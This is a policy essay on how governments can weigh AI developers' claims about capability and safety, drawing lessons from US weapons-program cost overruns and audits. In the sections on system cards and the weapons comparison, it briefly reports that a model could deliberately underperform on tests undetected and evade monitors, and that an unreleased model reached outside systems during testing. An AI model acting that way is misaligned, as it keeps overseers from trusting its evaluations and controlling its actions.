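# How governments can discount developer claims about advanced AI capability and safety

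## Why governments depend on what developers tell them

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) know far more about their systems than the governments that buy or regulate them. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, chooses the training data, runs most of the tests and holds the records of how people use the product. Officials learn much of what they know from the developer, so they have to decide how much to discount its claims, meaning how much to adjust each claim for who made it and how similar claims turned out. The US Department of Defense has faced the same problem for about sixty years, because it orders weapons that do not yet exist from companies that understand them better than it does.

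An episode from June 2026 shows the problem in AI. On June 9 the frontier developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws. It had filters meant to stop the public from using it that way, and Anthropic described these safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Three days later the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the filters. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the model off for everybody. The government lifted the controls on June 30. The same day, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claimed that a new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

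An official who reads that figure lacks most of the information needed to interpret it. Anthropic did not report the number of attempts or how much its testers varied the wording. Filters that stop 99.1% and 99.9% of attempts would both fit the claim, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 60% chance of getting through the first at least once and about a 10% chance of getting through the second. Anthropic adds that whatever gets through contains too little to help an attacker. That may well be true, but it too rests on the company's judgment of its own data.

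The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, tried both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong", but the company announced that verdict, not CAISI. The evidence against the safeguards also came from industry, in a report by Amazon. Nobody had an agreed scale for judging how serious the bypass was. Anthropic considered it minor because weaker models could find the same flaws, and is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic also had a large financial stake in the outcome. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it had recently filed paperwork to sell shares to the public.

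### Four kinds of claim

Developers' claims differ in what would prove them wrong and in how long that takes.

A claim of *measured capability* concerns what a system can do now. Anyone with access to the model can rerun a public benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and expose an inflated score within days of release. Checking is harder when outsiders lack the model or the details of the test. Anthropic reported that its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some filters removed. Only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5, so few people could check this result. Developers also make honest mistakes when they report test details. In a correction to its published test results, Anthropic said it had described a grading change that was not used in the runs behind one set of scores.

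A claim of *forecast capability* concerns what a system will be able to do by a given date. It can be checked when that date arrives, provided somebody wrote down the date and the measure. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. Sixteen days later OpenAI released the model and confirmed that it met the threshold. Forecasts can rarely be checked that quickly, and because OpenAI had said only "may", neither result would have proved it wrong. Weapons forecasts often cover a decade or more, and the programs that make them can delay the point at which they are checked. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*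 (2026) that several programs had delayed interim steps without changing the promised delivery date.

*Safety claims* state that a system will not cause a given harm, or that a safeguard works. A single failure refutes an absolute claim of this kind, and successful tests cannot rule out a failure after release. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief initial test. Anthropic disclosed this at launch. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak but omitted the institute's progress. Both statements were accurate, but a regulator who had read only the second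 would have been more reassured than the evidence warranted.

Graded safety claims are even harder to refute. When Anthropic released the successor models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents had made it less certain. It is hard to name an observation, short of a catastrophe, that would show "low" was wrong. The change depended on the company's willingness to revise its own opinion.

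The remaining kind of claim concerns the company's conduct, for example that it ran certain tests, guards its models against theft or follows its own rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company contains models during research, watches them during internal use and protects them after release. Nobody can confirm or refute these claims by using the finished product. That takes an inspector, an employee who speaks up, a leaked document or an accident, so a false claim can stand for years. Outsiders who object may lack the means to settle the matter. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

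### How a US weapons program runs

To buy a major weapon, one of the armed services describes a need, contractors offer designs, and the service sets up a program office of officers and civilian officials to manage the purchase. If the project gets through its early technical work, senior officials approve a baseline of cost, schedule and performance figures for measuring the results. The contractor then begins full development, building and testing prototypes. The military tries the weapon out, and production starts at a low rate before moving to full volume. At milestone reviews between stages, an official outside the program, called the milestone decision authority, must approve the program's plans before it can continue.

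In defense, the contractor and the program office make the promises together, and before approval neither gains much from pessimism. The contractor wants the contract and knows that a rival may bid lower. The program office is competing with other programs for money, and it builds its case partly from the contractor's figures. When a Pentagon official or a member of Congress hears what an aircraft will cost and when it will fly, the government's own staff are usually presenting the claim, including the contractor's optimism. This matters for the comparison with AI.

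Congress and the Pentagon have set up several bodies to check those promises. The Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, which took its present form in 2009, employs the Pentagon's own cost analysts. Before the main decisions to commit money to the largest programs, they prepare or review an independent cost estimate, which is a forecast by people who work for neither the program nor the contractor. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983, oversees operational tests, which the services' own test agencies run and in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions. The director approves the test plans and, before full production begins, reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the weapon works.

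GAO is not part of the Pentagon. It checks whether programs deliver what was promised and recommends changes, but it cannot stop a program or force anyone to follow its advice. Its 24th annual assessment, in 2026, covered 104 of the most expensive programs, on which the department plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. According to GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026), such programs have wasted billions of dollars since 1990, often without delivering anything usable.

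GAO depends on insiders too. For the 2026 assessment, its auditors took cost and schedule figures largely from the department's own reports and from program offices, and sent a questionnaire to 72 programs. Some of the standard reports they used dated from December 2023, because the department had not issued a full set for the following fiscal year. GAO judged the data reliable enough for its purpose. Still, even with a legal mandate and two decades of experience auditing these programs, GAO relies largely on documents that the programs produce.

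Not every program follows the full sequence. Since 2020 the department has offered six routes. One is a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding that should finish within five years, and 23 of the 104 programs were on it. A November 2025 strategy sets out further planned changes, such as tailoring test plans to the size and type of program. Most of the evidence on weapons comes from the older, slower system.

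### How a frontier developer reports on a model

AI developers have no equivalent of the baseline. Nobody outside the company approves a set of figures when it starts to train a model, so there is no earlier promise to hold the company to when the model is finished. Developers mostly begin reporting at that point, in a system card that describes the model's test results, limits and safeguards and is usually published on the day of release. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research center Simula, calls such cards an important means of public accountability and compares how far readers can verify different companies' cards.

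OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the card for GPT-6 Astra, makes several kinds of claim. OpenAI reports that the model has reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with suitable tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It also claims that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor and drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company says it now monitors the model for such behavior whenever customers have it use tools. An outsider could test the resistance to jailbreaks, at least in part, but the simulation uses OpenAI's own tasks, and only OpenAI can confirm the monitoring.

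In the same summary, OpenAI admits that Astra has become harder to monitor through its written reasoning, and that when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial exercises and that the model breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The disclosure counts in favor of the company's honesty, but it also means that a developer can report a test score honestly and still be wrong about what the model can do.

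Developers can revise cards after publishing them. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and noted in the card on September 22 that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, with new results in an appendix (OpenAI, 2026). An official who relied on the first version needs to know about the revision.

The card is based on the developer's safety framework, its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and it defines the "Critical" threshold. The company sets the pass mark, runs the test and announces the result, and it can also rewrite the rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said its framework was out of date and that it was rewriting it. OpenAI had decent reasons for this, since an unreleased model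 had just reached outside systems during a test. A weapons program can also change its baseline, but only if an official outside the program agrees.

California and the European Union now require some reporting by law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices correspond to those rules. OpenAI applies the framework's processes to models that it has released and, in some cases, to models that it uses only internally, where the danger is that a model might evade human oversight. Regulators may also receive reports and early access that the public does not. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the think tank Center for American Progress, describes a "voluntary framework" for frontier models that the US administration reportedly settled in early August and declined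 to publish.

A more demanding document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star", which suggests that the company does not yet have one that meets the standard.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers of developers' public documents can rarely tell the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Some of that secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of a model's defenses would help attackers. They propose third-party audits, in which an outside body with access to non-public information examines a developer's claims and practices. Developers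 currently grant such access mostly through one-off contracts, and can influence the timing, the scope and what the auditor publishes. Brundage and colleagues also concede that the strongest form of audit, which could rule out serious deception by the company, is not yet feasible.

### Buyers and regulators

A government that buys a system mainly worries about paying for something that does not work. It can protect itself by writing requirements into the contract, testing the system before accepting delivery and withholding payment. These protections assume that the agency knew what it wanted. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, found that vendors sometimes introduced an AI product when the agency had set no requirement for AI. The agencies were also not yet systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, including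 which contract terms and testing requirements had worked well, and without such records a buyer has little basis for discounting a vendor's claims.

A regulator worries about harm to people who never signed a contract with the developer. It can err by allowing the release of a dangerous system or by holding back a safe one. In June 2026 the US government feared that hostile users would get past Fable 5's filters. Anthropic saw the opposite error in the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users over a narrow flaw, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Both errors do harm, and officials who consider only one will discount developers' claims too much or too little.

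Whether a government should adjust a developer's claim up or down can depend on whether it is buying the model or regulating it. Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. An agency considering buying it for defense has reason to discount that claim until its own staff have tried the model. A regulator who did the same would be assuming that the model is less dangerous than the claim implies. Regulators have more to fear from a model that can do more than its developer reported, whether because the company withheld information or because its tests missed something.

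The same government is often both a developer's customer and its regulator. Bove reports that the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that Anthropic still relies heavily on federal contracts. With weapons, the Pentagon is mostly a buyer, and its auditors have looked mainly for exaggerated promises and much less for dangers that a developer had understated.

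## Five views on how far to believe developers

Some people think officials should discount a developer's claims, others that they should check them, and others that they should accept them for now and punish the developer if they turn out to be lies. A fourth group thinks governments already spend too much effort second-guessing developers, and a fifth objects that weapons programs offer few lessons about AI.

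### Adjusting claims by the record of similar ones

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, has made the best-known case for adjustment. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he reported that, after adjusting for inflation, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Forecasts had not become more accurate over the 70 years covered by his cost data, although forecasters had spent decades improving their data and models.

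Flyvbjerg argued that poor data and crude models could not explain this pattern, because errors from those causes would roughly cancel out and would shrink as methods improved. He blames optimism, where people sincerely expect their own projects to go better than experience warrants, and "strategic misrepresentation", where forecasters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win funding over rival projects. An official can seldom tell which of the two explains a given forecast. Reference-class forecasting works without that knowledge. It "cuts directly to outcomes", in Flyvbjerg's words, by correcting a forecast using the results of comparable past projects (the reference class).

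He illustrates the point with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, but it had not affected his answer. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

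Governments have taken up the idea. In 2003 the UK Treasury told officials to correct project estimates explicitly, using data from past projects, and the UK transport department adopted Flyvbjerg's method the following year. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* treats the method as established practice and lists economic incentives, optimism and misrepresentation among the causes of low estimates. Lorell, Leonard and Doll (2015), who studied six Air Force programs for the research organization RAND, similarly advised weapons planners in *Extreme Cost Growth* to give weight to what predecessor programs had cost and to be skeptical of promises that a new approach will make the next one much cheaper. A regulator following this advice would judge a developer's new safeguard partly by how well its earlier safeguards had worked.

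Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for new technologies, and that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the past. He answers that most projects are new only to the people running them and rely on well-known technology, but this is not obviously true of frontier AI.

Developers may also learn to game the adjustment. *Planning for the planning fallacy* gives the example of contractors who know that officials will add 25% to any estimate and therefore lower theirs by 20%. A contractor who would have said $100 million now says $80 million, and the official's 25% brings the figure back to $100 million. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, note that the method has spread while questions remain about its validity and where it applies.

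### Verifying claims instead

A correction based on past cases treats careful and careless developers alike. Brundage and colleagues would instead distinguish between them by giving outside auditors deep access to a company's models, records and staff. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024 and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. Companies "kind of write their own rules", he told Fortune. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, Kahn (2026) reports Brundage's point that independent laboratories test vacuum cleaner batteries to make sure they will not catch fire.

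Brundage and colleagues argue that developers' own testing falls short even when everyone means well. People inside a company may share the same blind spots and may not foresee how outsiders will use or attack a system. Developers must also judge whether their product is too risky to release while racing rivals to release it, and safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Outside testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States has already found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed.

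Their economic argument is less familiar. If buyers cannot see how safe a product is, a developer that spends heavily on safety gets no credit for it, because a less careful rival can make the same claims at lower cost. Audits would let the careful developer prove its claims. By this reasoning, discounting every developer's claims equally also has a drawback, because it does not reward the careful developer.

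In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) want policymakers to check whether a test result supports the claim that a company bases on it. This is a more modest request, and it needs no special access. For example, OpenAI said that its model GPT-4 had shown "human-level performance" on graduate exams. An official might accept every exam score and still doubt that the model could do a graduate's job.

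Verification costs more when the auditor has to provide more confidence. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. If only some companies take part, the responsible ones pay for audits while the public remains exposed to the rest. Kahn notes that qualified auditors are also scarce, partly because the companies they would examine make them lucrative offers. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain business from an audit requirement, although AVERI does not plan to carry out audits itself.

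### Requiring disclosure and punishing lies

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a lighter approach in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. The largest developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and system cards, and it would be illegal for them to lie about following those frameworks. Anthropic argues that existing whistleblower protections would then cover employees who report a lie, and that enforcers could concentrate on deliberate misconduct. The proposal also covered materially misleading statements. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, attorneys general could seek civil penalties, but a company would first have 30 days to correct a violation.

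One argument for this approach is its low cost. In comments on a draft report for California's governor, Anthropic wrote that transparency, if done thoughtfully, can be a "low-cost, high-impact" way to gather evidence about a new technology. The proposal would also have exempted small companies below a threshold, such as $100 million in annual revenue.

The case for relying on developers rests largely on their knowledge of how to test AI. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) quotes Anthropic's argument that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because AI evaluation methods go out of date within months. An agency that wrote today's best test into a regulation could still be enforcing it long after developers had moved on to better ones.

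Coglianese and Crum (2025), scholars without a product to sell, make a related case in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They think it is unrealistic to regulate AI with fixed rules that work like roadside guardrails. They favor management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to identify and control its own risks but lets it decide how. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' summary, *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), they reason that AI systems vary too much for a single set of detailed rules. Coglianese and Crum want more than disclosure, but they agree with Anthropic's 2025 position that technical choices belong with the people who understand the system.

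A ban on lying does not stop developers from making mistaken claims they believe, or from wording claims so loosely that no result could contradict them. OpenAI did the latter when it said that Astra "may meet" its hacking threshold.

Anthropic has since changed its position. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, supports state laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices but states that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI is advancing so quickly. In an essay of the same title, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

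### Overseeing less

Some people in government believe that checks now take far more time and money than they are worth. On May 28, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the realistic testing of new weapons, to cut its staff from about 94 to 46 and end most of its contractor support. He wrote that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. The armed services already run their own tests, and the Pentagon said the change would show them "greater trust".

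Hegseth expected the cut to save about $300 million a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. That is small compared with the $2.4 trillion that the department plans to spend on its most expensive programs, so the main argument for the cut has to be speed. Troops go without a weapon for as long as extra review delays it.

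Some experienced officials accept part of this. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, called the office valuable but "burdensome" and thought it might make sense to trim a role that had expanded over the years. A former senior defense official quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* doubted that equipment would become less safe, since the services do the tests and write the first evaluations. The official would have worried more if the order had changed testing standards, which it did not appear to do.

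Hegseth did not specify which functions were redundant. William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying in the Biden administration, replied that "you need to keep people honest", because program managers and the people who built a weapon may not admit they tested it badly. Kendall added that Congress sees the office as an honest broker whose reports offer a counterpoint to the services' accounts of their own programs.

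David Sacks makes the corresponding argument about AI. He was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and still advises President Trump on technology. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would require, among other things, risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside the companies. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A company with one family of models can spread the cost of an audit over a huge number of customers, while a business that adapts many small models for particular uses might have to pay repeatedly. Sacks thinks the plan "does not work at all" for such models.

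Sacks believes other forces already restrain developers. In September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down whenever they liked and should stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a defective product (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under liability, developers pay if their products do damage, so no official has to judge the developers' claims in advance. The European Union is extending strict liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was negligent. Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and employs three of Brundage's co-authors.

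Sacks has mocked Amodei's ideas as a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. VandeHei and Allen note another reply, that small models also carry risks, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

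### Doubting the comparison with weapons

An obvious objection is that weapons are a poor guide to AI. Several people have defended parts of it, but no prominent author appears to have argued it at length.

Outsiders can check claims about a released AI model sooner than claims about a weapon. A weapon can take more than a decade to develop, and few people outside the military ever get to try it, but Amazon's researchers were able to test Fable 5 within days of its release. If customers and rivals expose exaggeration that fast, developers have less to gain from it, and officials have less need to discount their claims by default.

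Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why tests of public products miss a lot. A company may use its most dangerous systems only internally or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers. As systems grow more complicated, their final output reveals less about how they produced it. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on tests.

AI companies also differ from weapons contractors in how they are funded. The Pentagon pays contractors to develop weapons, so a contractor with a low estimate can win public funds for a project that will cost far more. AI companies mostly spend their investors' money, so taxpayers do not cover the loss when a new model is late or disappoints. AI companies therefore have less reason to mislead officials about cost and schedule, though they still need to impress investors and, in some cases, win government contracts.

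The objection's most distinctive claim is that AI developers sometimes have a motive to exaggerate danger. A weapons contractor, by contrast, gains nothing by warning that its product may escape its owner's control. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of public fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* recommends "a modicum of skepticism" about Amodei's motives, because strict regulation would probably entrench his company and weaken its competitors.

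Developers' alarming claims can also serve as advertising. *Against Credulous AI Hype* suggests that Anthropic may have published striking claims about its Mythos model, while outsiders could not use it, to build excitement about something that was not ready. The article was a response to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had argued from the same facts that Anthropic probably meant what it said, because it was giving up enormous revenue by holding the model back. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wants society to work much harder on AI safety but still thinks that warnings have backfired. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that the people who warned most loudly oversold the technology and made its developers far more powerful than they deserve to be. On this view, a regulator who discounts only reassuring claims will believe alarming ones too readily.

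There may also be no suitable past cases to compare with AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity with pricing car insurance, where the insurer can look up the accidents of similar drivers. No such record exists for an AI catastrophe, and sixty years of data on late and expensive aircraft projects would not provide one. The argument is weaker for everyday claims about test scores or filters, where a record is beginning to build up.

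### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much delay a given amount of safety is worth. Much of it is about facts, beginning with how large and how regular the gap is between promise and result. If ten programs each cost 40% more than planned, an official who adds 40% to the next estimate will probably be close. If instead eight programs meet their budgets and two cost three times as much as planned, the average overrun is still 40%, but adding 40% would have been wrong for all ten. Errors also varied widely among Flyvbjerg's road projects, where traffic forecasts missed by only 9.5% on average, but half were wrong by more than 20% in one direction or the other.

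The cause of the gap matters as much as its size, because each remedy works on a different cause. Penalties may deter a company from lying, but they do little about sincere optimism. An independent reviewer can correct optimism if the people in charge want to hear the answer. If government staff benefit from a low estimate as much as the contractor does, punishing only the contractor will leave the staff's incentive in place.

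Brundage and Hegseth disagree most directly about which checks have narrowed the gap. Brundage expects outside scrutiny to change what companies do, while Hegseth considers some of it duplication. Even an accurate check can have no effect on decisions. Lorell and colleagues found that many of the Air Force programs they studied went ahead on unrealistically low cost estimates even though more realistic independent estimates were available.

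It is also unclear whether claims about AI are wrong in the same direction as claims about weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021, in which professional forecasters predicted progress on two difficult AI benchmarks. Progress was much faster than they expected, and experts in the field underestimated it even more. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems released in November 2024, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months. But mistakes by outside observers about capability do not show how accurate developers are about their own models or safeguards. If developers underestimate what their models will do and overestimate how well their safeguards will hold, applying the same discount to both kinds of claim would make the capability claims less accurate.

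Finally, a check that worked on weapons may have depended on conditions that AI lacks. The Pentagon can withhold payment from a developer, but a regulator that buys nothing needs some other power, such as the export controls on Fable 5. Aircraft testers can also expect a design to stay much the same for years, while an AI developer can change a model or its filters the week after an audit ends.

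## How far weapons programs missed their cost and schedule promises, and why

Contractors and program offices make promises about cost, schedule and performance, and the cost promises are the best documented. Once a major program enters full development, its office must report at least once a year how much it expects to spend and how many weapons it expects to buy. Researchers can compare the final report with the baseline to calculate how far off the cost promise was.

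### Measuring cost growth

Total spending is a poor measure of how far a program missed its cost estimate, because the Pentagon and Congress often change the number of weapons they buy. Most researchers use the cost per unit, which is the full cost of development and production divided by the number of usable weapons. But cost per unit also depends on the size of the order. Developing an aircraft costs the same whether the air force buys 50 or 100, and the first aircraft produced usually cost more than later ones because workers get faster with practice.

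Suppose an air force plans to spend $2 billion developing an aircraft and then buy 100 of them. It expects the first 50 to cost $55 million each and the next 50 to cost $45 million each, for a program total of $7 billion, or $70 million per aircraft. It later cuts the order to 50.

| Case | Development | Production | Cost per aircraft | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 100 aircraft | $2.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $70 million | none |
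| 50 aircraft, every estimate correct | $2.0 billion | $2.75 billion | $95 million | 36% |
| 50 aircraft, production 20% dearer than planned | $2.0 billion | $3.3 billion | $106 million | 51% |
| Same 20% error, restated for 100 aircraft | $2.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $80 million | 14% |

Even if every estimate was correct, the smaller order raises the cost per aircraft by 36%, although total spending falls by about a third. If production also costs 20% more than planned, the overrun per aircraft appears to be 51%. Recalculating for the 100 aircraft in the plan gives 14%, which is a fair measure of the forecast's error. A larger order lowers the cost per aircraft and can hide a real overrun.

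McNicol (2018), in *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, made this adjustment for 156 completed programs. He works at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. The adjustment lowered measured cost growth for about half the programs and raised it for the rest, compared with the measure the Pentagon uses to report overruns to Congress.

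McNicol also adjusts for inflation and measures cost growth from the original baseline. The choice of baseline matters because troubled programs sometimes get a new one. A 1982 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a program's unit cost rises past certain limits. Until Congress amended the law in 2005, the Pentagon could revise the baseline before an increase reached those limits and avoid reporting it.

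The measure still includes some spending that isn't due to bad forecasts. The Institute for Defense Analyses noted in a 2017 paper that the measure does not adjust for changes in what a weapon can do. If the Army decides halfway through a program to add a better radio, the price of the radio counts as cost growth, even though the Army is getting a more capable weapon.

### The size of the overruns

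RAND's 2006 study *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs* found a systematic bias towards underestimating costs, and more cost growth than earlier researchers had reported. According to a summary on the military news site DefenceTalk, the completed programs cost on average 46% more than the estimate at milestone B, the review at which officials approve full development. McNicol's average for his 156 programs was lower, at 34%. These averages depend a good deal on which programs a researcher includes.

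There is little sign that forecasts got better. Younossi, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?*, included some unfinished programs to cover more recent years. They found that growth in development costs had stayed high for three decades, with no significant improvement despite many attempts to reduce it. McNicol's data go back a little further and show one large drop in average cost growth, from 74% for programs approved in the late 1960s to roughly half that after the Pentagon reformed its reviews in 1969. When he left out the most extreme programs and allowed for budget conditions, he also found a slow decline of about 0.4 percentage points a year, or ten points in 25 years, but he does not know what caused it.

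Cost growth varied widely around the averages. Of McNicol's 156 programs, 28 cost less per unit than planned, while 43 overran by at least half, including 14 that at least doubled in cost. Those 43 programs must therefore account for more than half of all the net growth in the set, and growth in the other 113 can have averaged no more than about 22%.

A few programs can also drive the total overrun within a single service. *Air Force Major Defense Acquisition Program Cost Growth Is Driven by Three* (Leonard and Wallace, 2014) attributes the Air Force's overruns to the F-35A fighter and three space programs. Because some programs are so large, a moderate percentage overrun on a fighter fleet can cost more than a very high one on a missile.

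A program's size alone is not a reliable warning of high cost growth. *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* (Lorell, Payne and Mehta 2017) compared six Air Force programs that had extreme cost growth with four that had little. The six tended to be much larger, more complex and harder to develop, and all but one of the low-growth programs had smaller development budgets at milestone B. This suggests that large, complex programs are riskier, but the researchers chose the ten programs because they already knew how each had turned out, and they did not count the large, complex programs that went well. McNicol notes that earlier statistical studies instead found lower percentage growth in larger programs.

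All these averages leave out cancelled programs, because those have no final cost per weapon. The Pentagon cancelled 58 of the 311 major programs in McNicol's database that passed milestone B between 1965 and 2009, almost one in five. McNicol also had no cost estimate for 68 of the programs that reached full production. The averages therefore probably understate how often a promise to deliver a weapon at a given price proved badly wrong.

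### Late deliveries and abandoned programs

Schedules are harder to judge than costs, because a program office can put off announcing a delay. In its July 2026 assessment of 104 programs, GAO found that the largest programs' average expected time to deliver a first capability was more than 12 years, up from the year before. Some have yet to set a new delivery date, and others have kept the old one while postponing interim milestones.

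If a test slips by a year and the delivery date doesn't change, the program office has to make up that year by doing the later stages faster than planned, and new problems often come to light in those stages. The office may manage this, but GAO thinks the unchanged dates cast doubt on how realistic the estimates are, and it expects the 12-year average to rise. For an official judging a program, a missed interim step is better evidence than the stated delivery date, because the office can't dispute it as easily.

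Promising a shorter schedule has not solved the problem. Of the 40 programs GAO tracked on the Pentagon's five-year route between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technologies. Of eight current programs GAO examined, seven still have immature technologies and will need more development. GAO also found programs reaching the end of the route without a weapon that troops could use. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation that programs on this route should start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately.

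A month earlier, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition: Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) described several programs whose failure a cost percentage would not capture. One was OCX, a software-heavy system for controlling the Space Force's Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites. The Space Force ended the program in April 2026, after more than 13 years of development and more than $7 billion, because it had little confidence that OCX would deliver enough in time. It now plans to improve the old control system. Without OCX, operators cannot fully use the advanced features of working satellites already in orbit.

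The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) failed in another way. The program, estimated to cost $1.8 billion, was meant to give soldiers an augmented-reality headset for close combat. Since 2018 the Army has tried three versions in three separate purchasing efforts, and none has given soldiers a working capability. The Army received nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, but they fall short of what soldiers need, so it will store them and perhaps use some for testing. Someone who checked only whether the contractor had produced headsets would have counted this as progress. The Army is now planning another program to develop the capability.

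GAO's other cases include the F-35 fighter, whose original development program ended in 2024, more than a decade late and $250 billion over plan, and the Sentinel missile, whose estimated cost has risen by nearly $35 billion. The Navy ordered six frigates for over $3.4 billion before the basic design was finished, then stopped work on four of them in November 2025. GAO picked these cases to illustrate waste, so they are weak evidence of how the average program performs. They are useful as examples of the worst outcomes, which account for much of the money.

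### Changed plans or bad estimates

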